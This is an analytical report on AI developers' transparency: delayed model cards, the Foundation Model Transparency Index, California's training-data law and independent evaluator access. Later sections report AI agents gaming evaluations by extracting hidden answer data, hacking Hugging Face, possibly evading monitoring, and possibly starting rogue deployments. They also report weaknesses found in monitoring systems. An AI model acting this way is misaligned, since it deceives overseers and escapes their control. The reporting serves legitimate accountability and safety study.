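Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan, he said on X that Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or might have a new policy of withholding the results until a model reached all of its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

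### What Google added later

The results of 28 April, which remain in the 9 May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), show how much the first card had left out. Google tested for four kinds of danger: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and deception of the people overseeing the model. For each, it had defined one or more "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google took precautions. It had also set alert thresholds well below those levels to give itself time to prepare.

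Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level in that area if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. On a new set of 48 hacking challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 8 easy ones, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. It said it had sped up its work on safeguards and would test more often.

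So for more than a month, people were using a model that had already reached one of Google's own alert thresholds in testing, or would reach it once Google ran the test. The card doesn't say when Google ran the cyber tests, and the other evidence is mixed. In the April card, Google listed the framework tests among evaluations "held prior to release". In the May version, it rewrote that sentence without those words and moved the framework tests to a separate section, where it explained that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence" that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google's framework allows this kind of inference, because the alert thresholds leave a margin for improvement between rounds of testing. Commitment I is harder to satisfy this way, because the companies promised to assess the risks of a model before deploying *that* model.

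The delay would matter less if it were clear that Google had tested the model before releasing it and only written up the results afterwards. Google said it had, at least for its ordinary safety tests, but outsiders could not verify this without a dated account.

The two versions of the card also show why safety figures need explanation. For the same March model, the first version reported a 3.6% drop in text violations and a 4.2% drop in violations on questions about images, while the later version reported drops of 7.0% and 0.8%. Google attributed such differences to new and improved tests and warned readers not to compare the two sets of numbers.

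### The parliamentarians' complaint

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) carries the names of 63 parliamentarians, among them a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and asked it to do three things:

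- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background note to the letter, argues that Google broke the spirit of commitment I by publishing its first report weeks after the release, with no mention of outside tests. It says Google "explicitly violated" commitment VIII by not stating whether governments took part, even when reporters asked.

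The second charge is much stronger. In its April update, Google mentioned "third party external testers" but did not identify them or say whether they included a government. Google could hardly rely on the exception for secrets, which does not cover commitment VIII, and it did not try to in the replies that *Fortune* and *TIME* reported.

Google maintained that it was keeping its promises, and told *Fortune* that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). TIME reported that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the British institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. These details partly supplied the explanation that VIII calls for, but Google gave them five months late, to journalists, after a public complaint. VIII sets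 no deadline, so Google could argue that a late explanation satisfies it, but that reading would let any company put off explaining until somebody embarrassed it.

### Whether a preview counts as deployment

Google's main defence was that the March model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it, then publishes the model card when the finished version launches. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests.

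This has some merit, because a gradual release can expose faults while few people depend on the model, and a report on an early version may soon be out of date. The Seoul text also uses the word "deploy" throughout without defining it. If a company gives a prototype to fifty trusted customers under contract, few people would say it has deployed the model to the public.

The defence fits this release badly. Within days Google had opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users, explaining on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can also misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

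The April model card, which Google published 22 days late, described the same model that people had been using since March, so Google had not waited for an improved version. It ran the card's benchmarks on the experimental model of 25 March. In a footnote to the May version of the card, Google explained that it had renamed the model from "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

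OpenAI, by contrast, published a system card for GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, when it was releasing the model as a "research preview". It wrote that it had evaluated the model "prior to deployment" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI evidently regarded a preview as a deployment and saw no reason to withhold a card for one. The most sensible reading of the Seoul text is that a company deploys a model when people outside its control can use it, whatever the company calls the release. On that reading, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, or at the latest when the model reached the free app.

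### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Other companies released models without a card in 2025, and their explanations differed.

| Model | Released | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
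| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Dated 42 days later | None |

OpenAI's reason for skipping the card for GPT-4.1 has some support in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match the most advanced ones. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4.1 did worse on many benchmarks than its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, which it released two days later with a card (OpenAI, 2025). But risk doesn't track a model's overall rank. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted on the day of release that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 at coding, and OpenAI had published safety results for both of those. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a danger threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below. If companies report only on their best model, they can keep improving the cheaper ones, which businesses may use more widely, without disclosing how the improvements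 affect the risks.

xAI's case is the worst of the three. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no card eight days after the launch, and xAI did not say whether one existed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch date on Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. Even that date may flatter the company, since TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had still published no safety report for the model. Customers had reason to want one. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, ran its own tests and found the model "less aligned" than others it offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on resisting attempts to get round its safeguards.

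### The releases that followed

Google published a model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of the model's release in November 2025, as Willison noted. But it still withheld some of what the parliamentarians had asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested the model, and saw no reason it couldn't name them at release. Named testers could at least confirm the basic facts in Google's account.

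OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026. xAI now writes cards for its main models too. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. These dates show only that the cards existed by then, not whether each came out with its model. The timing matters more now that SB 53 requires a report at release.

Companies can change what a model card covers as well as when they publish it. In its 2026 card for Grok 4.20, xAI set out to assess the model's safety, with sections on malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. In its card for Grok 4.5, from the same year, xAI said the primary purpose was to describe the model's strengths and limitations "to inform where this model is most useful".

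## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and what companies keep from the public

Companies decide what goes into their own system cards, so their disclosures are hard to compare. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT tries to compare them in the Foundation Model Transparency Index by checking each company against 100 criteria. These cover far more than safety and include where a company gets its training data, what it spends on a model and how many people use it. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a large general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT.

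The index has had three editions. In the first, published in October 2023, ten companies averaged 37 points out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same criteria to 14 companies, which averaged 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, changed most of the criteria and scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.7. The project's website showed no newer edition in July 2026.

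### How the researchers score a company

The 2025 criteria, or indicators, fall into three groups:

- 34 *upstream* indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, human labour, computing power, energy and money
- 30 *model* indicators on the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release
- 36 *downstream* indicators on what happens afterwards, including who uses the model, for what, and how the company enforces its rules.

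Each indicator is worth one point, and a company either earns it or doesn't.

In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, and ten declined or never replied, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. One of the ten said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers thought the other six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, were too important to leave out, so they compiled reports on them from public documents. An AI agent helped with the search. For each company, it found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on eight.

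Two researchers then independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response. Many companies disputed individual scores or disclosed more, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

IBM earned the point for the cost indicator by estimating that its Granite 3 8B model had cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. Google received no point for Gemini 2.5 because it gave no figure, saying that total costs are highly confidential business information.

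IBM's breakdown is more useful than the total because outsiders estimating a model's cost often start from the final training run, which accounted for only a fifth of IBM's spending. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to disclose its costs. It spent $7–8 million, about 80% of it on the final run by the researchers' interpretation, so an estimate based on that run would have been close to the true figure.

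A company can also earn some points without supplying the information. If it trained its model on rented machines and doesn't know how much energy they used, it gets the point for saying so and naming the provider. The researchers also usually give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract.

### The 2025 results

| Company | Model | Who prepared the report | Score | Change from 2024 |
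|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | 32 | New |
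| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Researchers | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 | New |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores above produce their average.)

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The company earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Most of the large frontier developers, with the exception of xAI, scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Anthropic discloses almost everything that OpenAI does and a good deal more. OpenAI did better on only two indicators, those for its bug bounty and its policy on deleting users' data.

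The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, which the researchers declare. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 reports, so readers can check the scoring for favouritism.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Companies disclose the least in five areas:

| Area | Average score | What outsiders mostly cannot tell |
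|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% | Which languages and subjects the model has seen little of |
| Use of the model | 25% | How much people use it, and for what |
| Computing power and energy | 26% | What resources went into training it |
| Customers and effects | 29% | Which businesses and public bodies depend on it |
| Sources of the training data | 31% | Whose work the company used, and whether it paid |

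Secrecy about data also makes published test scores harder to trust. Twelve of the 13 companies publish results on what their models can do, but none adequately discloses how much the training data overlaps with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested, and buyers can't tell whether this has happened.

Only IBM and Writer disclose how much computing power their final training run used. Without that figure, outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets the legal definition of a frontier model. Ten companies disclose none of the key facts about environmental impact. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, not counting its purchases of clean energy. Some companies publish the footprint of an average query, but nobody can calculate the total without knowing the number of queries.

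No company gives detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic has disclosed the most about what people use its model for, in an analysis of a million consumer conversations. Without usage data, researchers can show, for example, that a model can give dangerous medical advice, but not how often it does. IBM and Writer say they have little of this information because their business customers run the models.

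Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies do not explain in their privacy policies whether they will remove a user's data from their training material if the user asks for deletion.

Even on risks, the main subject of the White House and Seoul pledges, the average score is 32%. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM published enough for others to repeat its tests. Three companies gave evidence that their safeguards work. All 13 publish their terms of use and a log of changes to the model, which customers expect and which help protect the company in court.

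### Whether companies became less open

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the article announcing the results, reports that the industry is withholding key information. Most of the fall in the average score, from 58 to 41, comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, so it is weaker evidence for the title than it seems.

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists changes in their scores, which imply that their average fell by five or six points, from about 55 to 49. That is about a third of the headline drop. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5, and they replaced five companies that must have averaged more than 60 in 2024.

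The nine companies were also scored on different indicators in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points. A few indicators became easier to meet. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

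Scores also depend on who prepared the report. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own, and companies that did so disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025, the researchers had to compile the reports on Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports that year scored 54 on average, and the rest 25. Some of that gap is probably due to secretive companies refusing to take part, but outside researchers also can't find facts a company hasn't published. This may explain part of Mistral's 37-point fall. Another part is due to the index covering an open Mistral model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

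The best evidence of a real decline is that companies have stopped disclosing some facts they used to disclose. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company gave this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out which kinds of request the model should refuse, but it published no such report for Llama 4. OpenAI described how it warns, suspends and bans users who break its rules in its GPT-4 system card, but included much less about this in its o3 card.

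Some lost points are less serious than others. Meta lost a point because it no longer gave the number of chips it trained on, but it did give the total chip-hours, from which a reader can estimate computing power more reliably than from the number of chips alone.

Several companies became more secretive, above all Meta and OpenAI, but the index's 17-point drop in a year overstates how much openness the industry lost. The six companies that appear in all three editions score about seven points higher on average than in 2023, although Meta has lost 23 points since then and OpenAI has lost 13. All of these scores predate California's new disclosure laws, which took effect in January 2026.

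### Why some companies disclose more

Five of the companies in the middle of the table (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. Anthropic's behaviour fits this, since it did not write a report but worked closely with the researchers on the one they had compiled. The forum's members tend to earn points where disclosure is easy, such as policies on acceptable use. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points.

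However, a company that had never heard of the index might do much the same, publishing what does it little harm and withholding what could help a rival. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Meta's fall to 31, just below DeepSeek, is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to avoid low scores, and xAI came joint last even though it competes with the forum's members. The harm each disclosure could do to the company seems to me to explain the pattern better than concern about rank.

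The researchers also found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose more. These four (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, against 29 for the other nine. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests. IBM advertises its models on this basis.

This is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and all four wrote their own reports. Among companies that did so, the gap narrows to 68 against 36. Amazon's 39 is also close to the scores of Google and OpenAI, which sell to consumers as well. Unlike the other three business sellers, Amazon is one of the large frontier developers. IBM has less to lose by explaining how it built its $10 million model. Wan and colleagues note that companies are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most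 computing power, which suggests that the value of the secret matters at least as much as the type of customer. One company also refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

### The reasons for withholding, and the replies

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's report has the same statement, that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect the company's competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that the amount of computing power used in training, combined with the model's size and a summary of its data, could help competitors reconstruct its approach.

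For many language models, the number of calculations in training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these figures can estimate the third. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ calculations and 1.2 trillion tokens, which imply a model of about 80 billion parameters.

But rivals can already make rough estimates, as the research group Epoch AI does for many models. The argument is much stronger for exact figures on the day of release than for rounded ones a year later, and it is no reason to keep the figures from a regulator who will treat them as confidential. Google's reason for not reporting environmental impact is that the industry has no standard method. That reason is even weaker, because a company can publish its figure and explain how it calculated it.

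Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet, since a list of sources can become evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. The legal risk explains the silence but hardly justifies it to an author who wants to know whether a company used her book. Companies also cannot rely on secrecy once a case is under way. In September 2026, Meta's list of the magazines it had used for training came before a federal judge in California. It included nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge called it "rather fanciful" that there had been only nine, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

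Companies face practical limits on what they can list. California legislators have considered a separate bill, AB 412, that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist and that companies have no realistic way to get it. This is a good objection to requiring a complete list of works, but it doesn't apply to naming the largest sources, which IBM has done.

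Companies also cite misuse as a reason for withholding information. Google warned that details of its data sources could help people "poison" the data by planting material online so that a model learns something harmful. That is a fair reason not to announce which websites a company will collect next, but it gives little reason to withhold the size of a dataset or the languages in it. Companies can also disclose some security information safely. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights against theft, a subject on which most White House signers had published nothing by the end of 2024.

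Wan and colleagues mention another motive, which companies do not state. A published report of a risk could help a harmed customer sue the company. This may be why companies publish so much more about their models' abilities than about their dangers.

In all these cases, the company judges its own reasons for withholding information. A lawyer quoted in the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argued that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

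### California's training-data law

California has taken part of that decision away from the companies. AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish what the statute, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), calls a "high-level summary of the datasets" behind any generative AI system that Californians can use. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 topics that the summary must cover. They come down to:

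- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the kinds of data and roughly how many data points there are
- whether the data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- what the data is for, and how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether collection continues
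- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and to companies of any size. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It contains no penalties, but the state could probably sue under its general law against unfair competition, and California's Justice Department has asked for money to enforce the disclosure duty.

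Companies have so far posted only brief summaries. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers the company's systems together and sorts the data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also working to comply.

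An illustrator who reads such a summary learns only that a company collects public material from the internet. It doesn't show whether her drawings were included, and the law does not expressly entitle her to know. Summaries this broad would probably not earn the index's points for data sources, which require companies to disclose the five largest sources of each kind. The EU now also requires a public summary of training data, and Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores in the next edition.

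### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) quotes its complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company makes three constitutional arguments:

- The state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
- Making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation.
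- The law is too vague for a developer to know what it must publish.

California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, like much of what sellers must disclose, and that they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The Open Markets Institute, which supports the state in court, adds that the public cannot govern AI products without basic facts about them.

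On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate than other speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. This is the weakest point in xAI's case. California says the company still has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, although companies can usually ask to show a judge confidential material under seal. But Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge only denied xAI emergency relief and did not rule that the law was constitutional.

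xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In September it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

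Her question is difficult for the state because the law does not define "high-level". If a summary as broad as OpenAI's is enough, xAI risks little by complying, but the public learns almost nothing. If California requires named datasets and meaningful quantities, the summaries become useful, but xAI's trade secret arguments get stronger. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

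## Access for independent researchers and outside evaluators

Outsiders can test models to learn some of what companies don't publish. Anyone with an account can test a public product, but the terms of service usually forbid the requests that make up a safety test. A company can also give selected outsiders deeper access under a contract, which usually limits what they may publish.

### The safe-harbour proposal

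In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to punish people who test released models in good faith. To find out whether a model will write hate speech or help with fraud, a researcher has to ask it to, which breaks rules the company wrote to stop abuse. The company can then sue the researcher or close their account without giving a reason.

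The 23 researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but described one case in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney's terms also warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

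Lawsuits were a more distant threat. Companies can sue under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections, and security researchers had faced such claims. Longpre and colleagues also pointed to OpenAI's defence against *The New York Times*, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

It is hard to tell how much research these threats prevented. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start.

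Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting faults. It would treat their tests as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive any terms of use that forbid them. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Only governments can protect researchers from prosecution, so the promise would not cover criminal charges. This matters because producing certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose.

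Under a *technical safe harbour*, a company would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. This is harder to run because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them access through traceable accounts. The University of Michigan had already played this role for studies of Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could offer an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore researchers' accounts that were suspended by mistake.

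In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid other people's data and report faults promptly. They would also have to keep the details of a fault confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law.

More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, including the journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

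### What companies changed

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. The other safe harbours they found covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, told American policymakers that Congress encourages companies to protect people who look for security holes, but does not encourage them to protect people who study AI safety. IBM's safe-harbour policy (2025) protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a researcher who showed that a chatbot gives men better medical advice than women would probably not qualify.

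HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking charges over good-faith security research. It extends similar protection to people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour, but only if the company whose model they are testing adopts it.

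### Reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a fault also needs somewhere to report it. This was one of the weakest areas in the scoring of the White House commitments. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws, so that companies can reproduce and rank them quickly.
- Companies should run disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of flaws and include a legal safe harbour.
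- The industry should build shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone the flaw may affect.

The reason for the third proposal is that a flaw in one model can also exist in a competitor's, and in hundreds of products built on either. If a researcher reports the flaw to only one developer, the others remain exposed.

Ellis draws similar lessons from software security in *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*. He founded Bugcrowd, which sells bug bounty services and would gain from more of these programmes.

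In software, the 90-day limit gives companies a reason to fix a flaw, because the researcher can publish once it expires. This works less well when a developer can't repair the flaw in three months. Publishing the details might then help people who want to misuse the model more than it helps its users, so the researcher has to decide how much to leave out.

### METR's review of four companies

A safe harbour gives researchers no more access than other customers have. Outsiders need the company's agreement to examine unreleased models or internal records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much access they can get and what they may have to accept in return.

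Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also answered questions about how its staff used AI, how it monitored its agents and how fast its models were improving. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

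METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR described this as an improvement on earlier contracts, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

The companies still had considerable power over the result. Each could redact or anonymise facts about itself, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave without public notice until it had approved some of its information for publication, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and dropped out before then.

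METR needs good relations with the companies, and said this had influenced the terms it offered and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of comparisons is a loss for regulators and customers, who would want to know which of the four has the weakest controls. METR said the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

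### What a test before release could not settle

METR's contract for testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gave OpenAI more control. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account. METR (2026) got remote access to the final model, to a version without safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

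| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check depended partly on the company's own figures.

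GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. But if a future model appears to misbehave less, it may only have learned to evade monitoring. METR wrote that evaluators could not rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said both sides understood the review as a check for secrets and that it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same kind of approval clause for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Redactions can be minor. Sato, a METR staff member, said those in its GPT-5 report covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and background on an interim report.

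### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded assessment* gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two at frontier AI companies.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could cause Anthropic to mislabel agents' activity, making the company much less likely to monitor them. METR said this weakness would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

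Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked for the investigation and limited its scope. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives it as 26 June to 13 July.

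In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Within days, outside experts published conditions for such arrangements in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

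The private negotiations were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Another person who had dealt with the companies explained that the information a company most wants to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

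### Independence, depth and the choice of evaluators

| | Safe harbour | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test | Anyone who follows the rules | Evaluators the company accepts |
| What they can examine | Mostly the public product | What the contract allows, sometimes including internal models and staff |
| When | After release | Before release, or while the company uses a model internally |
| Who decides what to publish | The researcher, after an agreed delay | The evaluator, within limits set by the contract |

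Evaluators under contract can still criticise the company. METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly broad questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. It published both its original review and a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

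This is good evidence that METR can publish an embarrassing review. But METR agreed that the model was safe enough in this respect, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if an evaluator found a danger serious enough to delay a profitable release.

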